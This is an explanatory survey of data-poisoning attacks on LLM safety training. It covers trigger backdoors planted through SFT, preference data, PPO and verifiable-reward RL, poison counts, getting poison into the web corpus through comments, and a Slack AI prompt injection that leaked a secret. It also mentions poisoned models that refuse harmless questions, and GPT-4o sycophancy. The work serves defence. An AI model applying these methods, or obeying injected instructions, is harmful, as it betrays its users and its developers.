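# Safety behaviors learned from training data that an attacker can also write to

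## How models learn safety behaviors and who can write to the training data

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one word fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. Developers rely on training for nearly everything they want from a model, including safety. When a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb, ignores an order hidden in a web page, or corrects a user who would rather hear praise, it does so mostly because its training favored such responses. The term *safety behavior* covers such protective tendencies.

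Some training examples come from web pages, datasets published by strangers, and the chatbot's users rather than from the developer. Anyone who can add or alter an example, a label or a rating has *write access* to the training run, and an attacker with write access can teach the model something the developer never wanted. The model learns this from its training data, just as it learns its safety behaviors. How much that matters depends on what each stage of training teaches and who supplies its data.

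### From web text to a chatbot

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model learns to predict what comes next in text taken mostly from the public web. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not teach it to refuse harmful requests. A pretrained model normally completes a harmful prompt with more harmful text, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

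Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with the responses it wants and trains the model to reproduce those responses. Preference training uses judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The developer can train a separate *reward model* on those judgments to score responses, or train the language model on them directly with direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model, another language model with a written rubric, or a short program that checks the answer.

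Models usually learn to refuse during SFT, and later stages refine the behavior. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI adds the relevant written policy to a safety-related prompt and has a reasoning model answer it. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains on the remaining examples, so that the new model learns to answer as if it could see the policy. In the RL stage, each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h · s*. The reward is therefore zero for a seriously unsafe response, however helpful, and low for a safe but unhelpful one.

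Models can also learn the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions prevail, through RL. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) trains a model to rank system messages above the application developer's messages, the developer's above the user's, and tool outputs such as web search results last. Each training task pairs a high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a lower-ranking message designed to make the model violate it. A Python program checks whether the response followed the high-ranking instruction. During training, an attacker model writes the hostile messages and revises its drafts based on the trained model's responses.

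Honesty has no training stage of its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company's reward signals are meant to measure, and the weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept the model from flattering people.

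*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods Anthropic used in safety training: synthetic documents in the style of pretraining text, SFT on conversations, and a varied set of RL environments. Each lowered the rate at which Claude misbehaved in tests.

Outsiders can see the proportions only where a developer publishes its data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists each source. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model holds 2,268,468 prompts. Of these, 89,642 (about 4 percent) are safety prompts from three public datasets, and 83,054 come from WildChat, a collection of messages that members of the public typed into a chatbot. The DPO set has 11,881 safety prompts out of 200,000. The RL data, roughly 100,000 prompts on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, has no safety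 category. On the developers' own safety tests, the model scored 65.8 after SFT, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after RL, so it had reached most of its final score by the end of SFT.

### Who can write what

The table lists the main groups with write access, from the public web inward.

| Who | Stage | What they can write |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and commenters on the web | Pretraining | Whole pages, or a comment on someone else's page |
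| People who publish datasets | SFT, preference training | Prompts, responses, preference labels |
| Paid annotators | SFT, preference training | Responses, judgments between responses |
| Users who rate answers | Preference training, and RL through the reward | Ratings, and prompts if the developer reuses conversations |
| Customers of fine-tuning services | Further fine-tuning of their own copy | Complete examples |
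| Models that generate synthetic data | Every stage | Documents, prompts, responses, scores |

Public safety data can come from all of these kinds of author except the web commenter and the customer. A developer who downloads WildGuardMix, one of the three safety datasets in the Olmo mixture, gets text from several of them. Its 86,759 training items combine synthetic prompts, real conversations between users and chatbots, and text that annotators had written for earlier datasets, according to *WildGuard* (2024).

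Supplying a prompt gives an attacker much less control than supplying the response. The Olmo developers kept the WildChat users' questions but had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, write new answers to them and to the safety prompts. For DPO, they took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. A hostile WildChat user could therefore supply training prompts but could not dictate the responses, which came from other companies' models.

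Whoever writes a model's training data has considerable influence over its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft answers to ethical dilemmas and then rewrite each draft to fit Anthropic's written principles. A model trained without the rewriting step misbehaved 19 times as often as one trained with it.

There is less evidence about hostile annotators. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that attackers could infiltrate them, but add that the practicality of this is "less well studied". Customers of fine-tuning services don't need to infiltrate anything, because the service lets them upload their own examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of access, in which the attacker uploads data and observes the output but has no direct access to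 the weights. The attack affects only people who use that customer's copy of the model.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe". That may well be true of transcripts that a company writes in-house, but it is a poor description of a mixture like Olmo's. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check whether it is true.

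### Poisoning, backdoors and how researchers count success

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. The trigger can be a word, phrase, format or topic. A typical safety backdoor makes a model answer harmful questions when the trigger is present and refuse them as usual otherwise, so ordinary safety tests tend to miss it.

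The standard measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behavior occurs. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write it as

Pr [ π(T(x)) ∈ B ],

where x is a test question, T(x) is the same question with the trigger added, π is the finished model and B is the set of responses that the developer forbids. The figure depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Hu and colleagues, for instance, draw 32 responses to each prompt and count a success if a single one contains the attacker's command, on the reasoning that a deployed model meets the trigger many times. Such a rate can be far higher than one based on single responses. Nor does a high rate alone show that the model behaves normally otherwise, so careful studies also report results on clean inputs and on inputs with a near-miss of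 the trigger.

### Why an attacker's example counts like the developer's

A model's safety behavior is stored in its weights, so whatever determines the weights also determines that behavior. The model has no separate list of rules unless someone puts one in the prompt, and even then its tendency to follow those rules is learned.

In SFT, the weights come from minimizing a sum. For a prompt x and a wanted response y, a model with weights θ gives y some probability π(y | x), and the loss on that example is −log π(y | x). The loss is close to zero when the model already finds y very likely and large when it does not. Sanderson and colleagues write the training objective as the average of this quantity over the whole dataset. Now sort the dataset into the developer's safety examples, S, and the examples that other contributors supplied, O. Apart from a constant factor, the objective is

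L(θ) = Σ_S [ −log π(y | x) ] + Σ_O [ −log π(y | x) ].

Training changes θ in a direction that lowers L, and that direction is a sum with one term per example. Each term depends on x, y and θ, not on who wrote the example. The split into S and O is only for the reader's benefit. Training doesn't use it, so an attacker's example in O has the same coefficient as the developer's examples in S. The attacker may also have written part of S if the developer took it from a public dataset.

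Preference training has the same form. For a prompt x and a response y⁺ that someone preferred to y⁻, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. DPO replaces the score with a measure of how far the model has raised the probability of a response since SFT. In both cases, an attacker who swaps the labels on a pair reverses the direction in which that pair moves the weights, and the formula again doesn't include who wrote the data.

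A developer could easily weight each example's loss by how much they trust its source. But that weight has to come from a reliable record of origin outside the text, and the usual training set-up has no such record.

The argument is weakest for RL with program-checked rewards. Sanderson and colleagues point out that GRPO, an RL method that compares several responses to one prompt, uses no outside preference labels when a fixed rule scores the responses, so an attacker has no labels to corrupt. In IH-Challenge, a hostile model writes part of every prompt by design, and training still improves the defense because the developer's program decides what earns a reward. But a program cannot check every behavior. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its refusals) out of their tasks because a Python script cannot grade them objectively. Rewards for such behavior come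 from models or people, so whoever trains those models or provides the ratings can again influence what the model learns.

### Overriding a behavior and adding an exception to it

An attacker's examples can weaken a model's refusals everywhere, or leave them in place but add an exception. Li and colleagues call the first effect "safety alignment drift" and the second "trigger-backdoor insertion", and acknowledge that one attack may produce both.

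A small calculation shows why adding an exception takes so much less data than overriding the behavior. Suppose the dataset contains *a* examples of refusing one harmful question and *b* examples of complying with it, and let *p* be the probability that the model refuses. The loss is −a log p − b log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = a/(a + b). With 900 refusals and 100 compliant answers, the best-fitting model refuses nine times in ten. An attacker who wants to override the refusals has to outnumber them, and the developer can prevent that by adding more.

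When the attacker uses a trigger, their examples do not conflict with the developer's. The developer's 900 examples contain the plain question and the attacker's 100 contain the question plus the trigger, so the model can learn a separate probability of refusal for each input. A model that always refuses the plain question and always answers the triggered one fits all 1,000 examples perfectly. Adding 9,000 more refusals of the plain question would not contradict this backdoor, because none of them shows how to respond when the trigger appears.

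Souly and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each fine-tuning set contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of plain harmful questions, alongside ordinary harmless material. The model learned both to refuse and to comply, which would not have happened if the two kinds of example had simply cancelled out. One version, trained on a set of 1,000 examples that included 100 poisoned ones, refused every harmful question without the trigger, complied with 96 percent of those with it, and refused 93 percent of those with a similar but wrong trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

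The calculation treats the model as a lookup table with an independent entry for every input. In a real model, inputs share weights, so training on one input changes the response to others. This can help either an attacker or a defender. For example, clean data can weaken a backdoor without containing its trigger. In a different test, Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switched its answers to German, then trained it on German questions with English answers. With 100 or more of these examples, the attack success rate fell below 30 percent. The examples did not need to contain the trigger, because learning to answer in English apparently carried over to inputs that did.

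Training can also change a model's behavior beyond the training examples in ways the developer doesn't want. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only benign examples could compromise the safety of models that already had safety training, even though the data contained no harmful text for a later refusal to contradict. An attacker can also make a model refuse more rather than less. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that adds refusals of harmless questions to the safety data, all in the form of safety examples, so that the model turns away people it should help.

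### What else an attacker needs

An attack can work even when the poisoned data and the safety data are in different training stages. Hu and colleagues poisoned only pretraining, ran clean SFT, DPO and RL afterwards, and still found a working backdoor at the end. Being in the same stage doesn't guarantee success either, because the poisoned examples still have to get into the dataset, pass the filters and survive whatever training follows.

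*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard the first two steps are on the open web. Without posting anything online, the team swapped test text into the comments on archived web pages and ran those pages through the published filters used for Olmo's pretraining data. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 percent had a recognizable comment system. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of the extracted pages then passed the rules on length and repetition, the English check and the quality classifier. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 percent.

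An attacker who wants *n* documents in the corpus must therefore try to comment on about *n*/0.0013 pages. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor in the models they pretrained. Getting that many into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could handle. The true number may be a little higher, because the estimate counts every page with a comment system as open and some platforms require a login. Online advertisements did not work at all as a route into the corpus, because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

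Fine-tuning data also passes through filters, but there is less evidence about this stage. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) observes that earlier poisoning studies mostly assume that the poisoned examples are already in the training set. Success rates measured this way don't account for the chance that the examples never get in. Screening for harmful content is not a complete defense, because examples that look benign can also weaken safety.

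A poisoning attack also has to survive later training on clean data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate dropped to nearly zero. Graf and colleagues tested a pretraining attack that made models favor one company over a rival. After clean supervised fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40 percent of this bias, and one with 709 million retained under 15 percent. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack held up better in the larger model. After clean post-training, it succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts at 4 billion parameters and 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion, by a generous measure that allowed 32 tries per prompt. One possible reason for the difference is that Graf's bias applied everywhere, while Hu's behavior appeared only with a trigger that was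 absent from the clean data. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

Preference training can suppress a backdoor without removing it. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during SFT, and both clean DPO and clean RL with a reward model brought its success rate to near zero. Poisoned preference data could still reactivate it.

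## Refusal training poisoned at one stage and at two

### A backdoor planted through human feedback

Early backdoors in language models mostly had narrow targets, such as making a model write negatively about one company. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) instead tried to use preference training to plant a trigger that would make a model answer any harmful request.

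The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's study is an annotator. In the pipeline they imitated, each annotator writes a prompt, reads two responses from a model and marks the less harmful one. The attacker writes harmful prompts that end with the trigger and marks the more harmful response. The developer trains a reward model on all the annotators' judgments and uses it in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of RL. To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr took Anthropic's public harmlessness data, about 42,500 pairs of responses, added the trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs.

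The reward model was easy to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr measured how often it scored the safe response in a test pair above the harmful one. With clean training data, a 7-billion-parameter (7B) reward model did so for 73 percent of pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. With 212 poisoned pairs, or 0.5 percent of the data, that figure fell to 42.5 percent for triggered prompts, meaning the harmful response scored higher more often than not. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74 percent, so a developer who tested only those would not have detected the poisoning.

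Getting the backdoor into the chat model took about ten times as much poison as getting it into the reward model. At both 7B and 13B, it appeared only when the attacker controlled around 5 percent of the pairs, or some 2,100. One reason is that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts during PPO, but the model writes its own responses. Rando and Tramèr could lower the requirement to 3 percent by running PPO for two passes over the data, which made the backdoor weaker, or by poisoning only prompts about murder, which made it narrower. They considered 5 percent probably impractical for a real attacker and suggested that training on human feedback might be inherently robust to small amounts of poison.

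Before preference training, Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses from the same poisoned dataset, "out of simplicity", so their attacker had written to two stages of training. They state that the attack also works when the supervised fine-tuning data is clean, but their main experiments used poisoned data in both stages.

### How many poisoned examples SFT needs

Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning SFT without any preference training and found no general backdoor, even with 10 percent of the data poisoned. Later studies did produce general backdoors, with far less poisoned data. Souly and colleagues, for example, needed only 100 poisoned examples to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a refusal backdoor that worked on new questions. The content of the poisoned examples may explain the difference. In Anthropic's pairs, the response that annotators rejected is often just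 evasive or slightly rude, whereas Souly and colleagues trained on full answers to harmful questions, which they collected from a jailbroken model and checked with a grader.

They then varied the amount of clean data around the poison, from 1,000 examples in total to 100,000. This had little effect on the attack. A hundred poisoned examples make up 10 percent of the smallest set and 0.1 percent of the largest, so a percentage is a poor guide to how hard the attack is. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the Llama results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

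attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k).

The success rate stays constant as the dataset grows only if 0.86^k · log n does too. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log n by 5/3, so *k* must rise by log(5/3)/log(1/0.86), or about 3.4. On this curve, an attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations produce a different formula, so this exact one deserves little weight. But the direct measurements are consistent with such a small increase. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80 percent success between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

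The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. On a set of 1,000 examples, lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90.

In PPO, it is less clear that the number of poisoned prompts matters more than their share of the data. Rando and Tramèr got a stronger backdoor from one pass over data with 5 percent poison than from two passes at 3 percent, even though the two passes exposed the model to more poisoned prompts. They took this as a sign that the share mattered more in their setting.

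The German backdoor stood in for harmful compliance. Later training on German questions with English answers stood in for safety training, and it weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that had learned the backdoor during pretraining. Training on 2,000 corrective examples reduced the attack success rate to almost zero, whether or not the model had first gone through 52,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning.

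These results are encouraging for developers, but the test was favorable because the corrective examples addressed exactly the behavior that the backdoor produced. Souly and colleagues add that OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely adjusts only a small number of weights, so the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor may have been unusually easy to overwrite. They do not claim to have shown an attack that survives realistic post-training.

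### Ninety examples among 4,500 refusals

Sanderson and colleagues combined the two kinds of attack. Their SFT set has 24,500 examples, with 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. In 90 of the refusal examples (2 percent), they added a trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The trigger was an ordinary English sentence that they did not optimize.

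Those 90 examples are about 0.4 percent of the SFT set. After one pass through the data, the model complied with over 90 percent of new harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none of those without it.

If the poisoned examples had lacked the trigger, their 90 compliant answers would have been mixed with 4,410 refusals, and the best-fitting model would have complied only about 2 percent of the time. The poisoned examples also don't need to appear often. Training took about 1,530 steps with batches of 16, so a poisoned example came up roughly once every 17 steps.

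Spot checks are not much use against so few poisoned examples. A reviewer who reads 100 random examples from the full set has a 69 percent chance of seeing none of the 90. If the reviewer knows to look only at the refusals, the chance of missing them all drops to 13 percent. A classifier that searches the responses for harmful text would probably do much better, since each poisoned example has a harmful answer where a refusal should be, but the experiment did not include one.

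Poisoned examples are harder to find in preference data by screening for harmful text. Rando and Tramèr point out that developers deliberately collect harmful prompts and responses for preference training, to penalize them. A poisoned pair can contain the same text as a clean one, apart from the trigger, with the labels swapped.

### Poison in SFT and in DPO

Clean DPO or PPO suppressed the SFT backdoor in every model that Sanderson and colleagues tested. They used the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr for this second stage. To poison it, they added the SFT trigger to some prompts and swapped the labels.

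The table gives their results for SFT followed by DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The numbers of pairs are estimates that assume training on the whole dataset of 42,500.

| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 850) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 60.8% |
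| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (about 425) | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare three ways to allocate a total poisoning rate of 1.5 percent and find that splitting it between the stages works best. That total adds percentages of two different things, refusals and preference pairs. Counting examples instead shows that the split attack needs even less poisoned data than they suggest. It succeeds every time with about 450 poisoned examples, while the attack on DPO alone succeeds 92.8 percent of the time with about 640. Roughly 22 poisoned examples in the SFT data replaced a few hundred poisoned preference pairs.

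They call their main finding the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that each attack looks negligible when a developer tests it alone. That description fits the SFT attack well but is odd for the DPO attack, which reached 92.8 percent on its own.

### Poison in SFT and in PPO

With PPO, each attack looked negligible alone. Clean PPO suppressed the SFT backdoor, and poisoning 5 percent of the preference pairs after clean SFT produced almost no harmful compliance. When Sanderson and colleagues combined the 90 poisoned refusals with 5 percent poisoned pairs, the attack largely succeeded on the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

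Success rates count a vague "yes" the same as detailed instructions, so the responses were also scored with a clean reward model. For Llama-3 8B, responses to triggered and ordinary prompts got clearly different scores only when both datasets were poisoned. In the SFT dataset, poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals, about 22 examples, was enough. Adding more SFT poison made the responses more harmful even where the success rate barely changed.

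Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack completely, even with 10 percent of the pairs poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the attack works only on models above a certain capacity. Their chart of success rates for the combined PPO attack is labeled with the name of this resistant model, presumably by mistake.

### Why the effects add in one case and depend on each other in the other

Sanderson and colleagues describe the two attacks as "additive" under DPO and "complementary" under PPO, but they don't explain the difference. It may come from the training objectives.

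Both methods reward the model for preferred responses and penalize it for moving away from the SFT model. Let *c* be a compliant response to a triggered request and *d* a refusal. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the odds of compliance satisfy

log [π(c)/π(d)] = log [π_SFT(c)/π_SFT(d)] + [r(c) − r(d)]/β,

where r is the reward that the preference data implies and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term on the right depends on the SFT data and the second on the preference data. Poison in either dataset raises its own term, and the model complies when the total is high enough.

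This matches the DPO results. Clean preference pairs make r(c) much lower than r(d), and this difference evidently carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the total is negative even after heavy SFT poisoning. Enough poisoned pairs can make the second term positive and plant a backdoor without any SFT poisoning. With fewer poisoned pairs, adding SFT poisoning can make the total positive. The effects add in log odds, so the success rates in the table don't add up in any simple way.

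PPO has the same ideal solution as DPO, but it has to find it by trial and error. DPO trains on prewritten pairs of responses, so the attacker's harmful response changes the weights even if the model would never have produced it. In PPO, the model can earn a reward for compliance only after it complies. Suppose a model with clean SFT complies with 1 in 10,000 triggered requests. Poisoning 5 percent of the data gives PPO about 2,100 triggered prompts, so at one response per prompt, the expected number of compliant responses over the run is 0.2. The poisoned reward model would score compliance highly, but PPO would probably have no compliant responses to reinforce. If SFT poison raises the compliance rate to 1 in 2, PPO would have about 1,050.

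When both stages are poisoned, the SFT data teaches the model the harmful responses, and the reward model keeps PPO from training them away. PPO's KL penalty also helps the attacker, because it discourages the model from moving away from an SFT model that already has the backdoor.

A three-stage experiment by Sanderson and colleagues supports this account. They poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. Clean DPO removed most of the harmful behavior, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. When they poisoned DPO and the reward model instead, the backdoor persisted to the end of PPO.

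The same reasoning could explain why Rando and Tramèr's attack worked with clean SFT data and Sanderson's did not. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on thousands of firm refusals before PPO began. Rando and Tramèr used no such set of refusals, so their models may still have written harmful responses often enough for the reward model to reward them.

The account doesn't explain why Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack. The two pipelines also differed in more than the objective. Sanderson and colleagues updated all the weights in DPO, but in PPO they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This could explain some of the difference in results.

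### What this means for a developer who checks one stage

A developer who can vet only one dataset should probably choose the preference data. In these experiments, clean DPO or PPO suppressed every SFT backdoor, including one from 180 poisoned refusals. If the developer vets only the SFT data, an attacker can still plant a backdoor through DPO with about 640 poisoned pairs. With PPO, vetting either dataset would have stopped Sanderson's attack, but Rando and Tramèr reported a successful attack after clean SFT, so it is risky to rely on vetting the SFT data alone.

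Testing each stage's data separately can miss a backdoor that needs poisoned data at both stages. Suppose one team at a company trains a model on a new SFT dataset and then on trusted preference data, and checks it for harmful behavior. A second team tests a new preference dataset by running PPO on a model trained on trusted SFT data. Both datasets could pass even if the teams knew the trigger, but a model trained on the two together would have the backdoor. In practice the teams would not know the trigger, so testing the finished model might not reveal the backdoor either.

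Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training "deactivates rather than eliminates" an SFT backdoor, but their evidence is mostly indirect. In the two-stage experiments, the preference data was either clean or poisoned from the start, so no backdoor disappeared and then returned. The three-stage experiment tested whether a backdoor would return after disappearing, and the SFT backdoor stayed suppressed. This result is more encouraging than the word "deactivates" implies, but developers can't rely on it in general because other backdoors have survived clean training.

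The combined attack also seems to need a common trigger. Sanderson and colleagues tested two uncoordinated attackers with different triggers, one poisoning the SFT data and the other the preference data. They scored Llama's responses with a clean reward model, on which lower scores mean more harmful responses. After DPO, the average score was 1.14 for ordinary prompts, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the preference-data trigger. Using both triggers gave about the same result as the preference-data trigger alone. After PPO, neither trigger had much effect. The danger therefore comes mainly from one attacker, or a coordinated group, with write access to both datasets.

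Poisoning both stages is easier if a developer uses the same data for each. Rando and Tramèr took their SFT examples from the preference dataset for convenience, so a single dishonest annotator in their pipeline would poison both stages with the same trigger.

All of this evidence comes from small models. Sanderson's models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and commercial models go through many more rounds of post-training. The larger models were more vulnerable under PPO, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Each attack used a fixed trigger phrase and simply changed a label or answer. A cleverer attacker might need less poisoned data, and a developer who filtered the data might force them to use more. Sanderson and colleagues determined the success rates by reading the responses to 250 test requests.

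### Attackers who can only change labels

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the annotator writes both the prompts and the labels. Many annotators only choose between two responses that someone else supplies, so they can't add a trigger. They can still push the model's behavior in a chosen direction on all inputs, and two recent papers work out how many labels that takes.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple reward model that multiplies *n* fixed features of a response by *n* learned weights. When a developer fits it to *N* labels, the fitted model depends on the labels only through *n* weighted sums of them. If *N* is much larger than *n*, many sets of flipped labels give the same sums and therefore the same reward model, so the attacker can pick the smallest set. Collecting more data without using a richer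 reward model can therefore give the attacker more ways to get the same result with fewer flipped labels.

They tested the idea on an existing attack that flips 5 percent of labels to make a model write longer answers. Their method needed 8 to 13 percent fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs and 20 to 30 percent fewer on one of about 161,000 pairs. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset with fewer pairs than features. The attack became weaker on the largest dataset, where the increase in one model's answer length dropped from 55 percent to 27 percent. Longer answers are a much easier target than unsafe ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how many flipped labels it would take to undo refusals.

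Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a lower limit on the number of label flips for a simplified version of DPO. Their model is log-linear, meaning that a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. Let Δ be the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, and let *m* be β times the amount by which training has so far favored the preferred response. The gradient of the pair's loss is −βΔ · σ(−m) with the correct label and βΔ · σ(m) with the flipped one. Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly βΔ, whatever the model has learned so far.

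The attacker must then find a set of pairs whose fixed contributions add up to the right total. If the features of each response have length at most 1, a single flip contributes at most 2β. To make training end at a target model, the attacker must cancel the clean data's gradient there. If that gradient has length *G*, the attack takes at least G/(2β) flips. A developer could use this limit to show that a contractor who labeled only a few hundred pairs could not have produced a given change. For now, this works only in the log-linear case, because the effect of a flip in a full neural network generally depends on the current weights.

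### Rewards from a program

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers to set the reward, so there are no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that poisoned prompts can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Each poisoned prompt combines a harmful request with a problem whose solution the reward program can check. The wording leads the model either to respond to both or to refuse and leave the problem unsolved. The program works as the developer intended and rewards correct solutions. A refusal earns nothing, so training gradually makes refusals less likely when the trigger is present. About 200 such prompts were enough in training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, and the number needed hardly changed with the size of the set.

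Before any training, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 23 percent without the trigger and 31 percent with it, because the trigger is itself a mild jailbreak. After training on the poisoned data, the rate with the trigger was 64.5 percent. On ordinary requests, the model was about as safe as one trained on clean problems and just as good at mathematics.

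Guo and colleagues also compared poisoning RLVR with poisoning SFT and human feedback. SFT was the most efficient, since about 50 poisoned examples matched the effect of 200 in RLVR. Poisoned human feedback was the least effective, which fits Rando and Tramèr's experience. But the RLVR backdoor generalized to other kinds of harmful task more often. It succeeded 82 percent of the time on tasks such as writing malicious code or misusing software tools, compared with 39 percent for an SFT backdoor built from the same number of examples. Two defenses designed for backdoors cut the SFT backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent but left the RLVR backdoor's at around 60 percent.

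OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training can use hostile prompts safely because its program checks the safety behavior, whereas the program in Guo's attack checks only the mathematics. A developer could close this gap by also scoring the safety of each response, but that score would have to come from another model with its own training data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's trigger, a long set of instructions, is easier to detect than the short phrases that work in SFT.

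## Instruction hierarchy and a backdoor that defeats it

Refusals protect against users who ask for something harmful. An assistant that reads email and web pages also needs protection from people who never talk to it but can put text where it will read it. In a prompt injection, such a person hides an instruction in the text, hoping the model will obey it instead of its user. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) recounts a demonstration against Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's messages. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague asked the assistant for a secret from a private channel, its search returned both the secret and the attacker's post. The assistant followed the instruction and wrote a link with the secret encoded in it. Clicking the link sent the secret to the attacker.

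The usual remedy is to teach the model an instruction hierarchy. The model learns the hierarchy from training examples, as it learns to refuse, so an attacker who can write to the training data can add examples that teach something else.

### The ranking and its origin

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, even one from a stranger. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs. OpenAI, which published the work, later placed application developers between the system and the user.

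Guo and colleagues give an exact version of the rule in their work on IH-Challenge. Let B be the set of responses the model may give, which at first contains every possible response. Take the roles in order from the highest, and let C be the set of responses that satisfy the current role's instructions. Then

B becomes B ∩ C if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise B stays the same.

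The model therefore follows lower-ranking instructions only when they are compatible with everything ranked above them. Taken literally, this rule would let a web page add any instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one, such as a request to plug a product at the end of a summary. Stricter versions teach the model to ignore all instructions in the material it reads.

### Teaching the ranking with examples

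The simplest hierarchy has two levels, the developer's prompt and the data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary prompts to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices. A caller could get free calls by playing the right tone on a toy whistle. Phone companies eventually fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, and StruQ tries to do the same for language models. A program puts the prompt and the data in separate slots, with reserved markers between them, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data.

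The model still has to learn that only the prompt slot counts. Chen, Piet and colleagues started with a public set of instructions and responses and left half of it unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example had a data part, they appended an instruction from some other example to it. Sometimes they put a fake answer first, so that the original task looked finished. The target response still answers only the real instruction. If x is the input with the injected instruction and y⁺ is the response to the real one, the objective is ordinary SFT:

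L_StruQ = Σ [ −log π(y⁺ | x) ].

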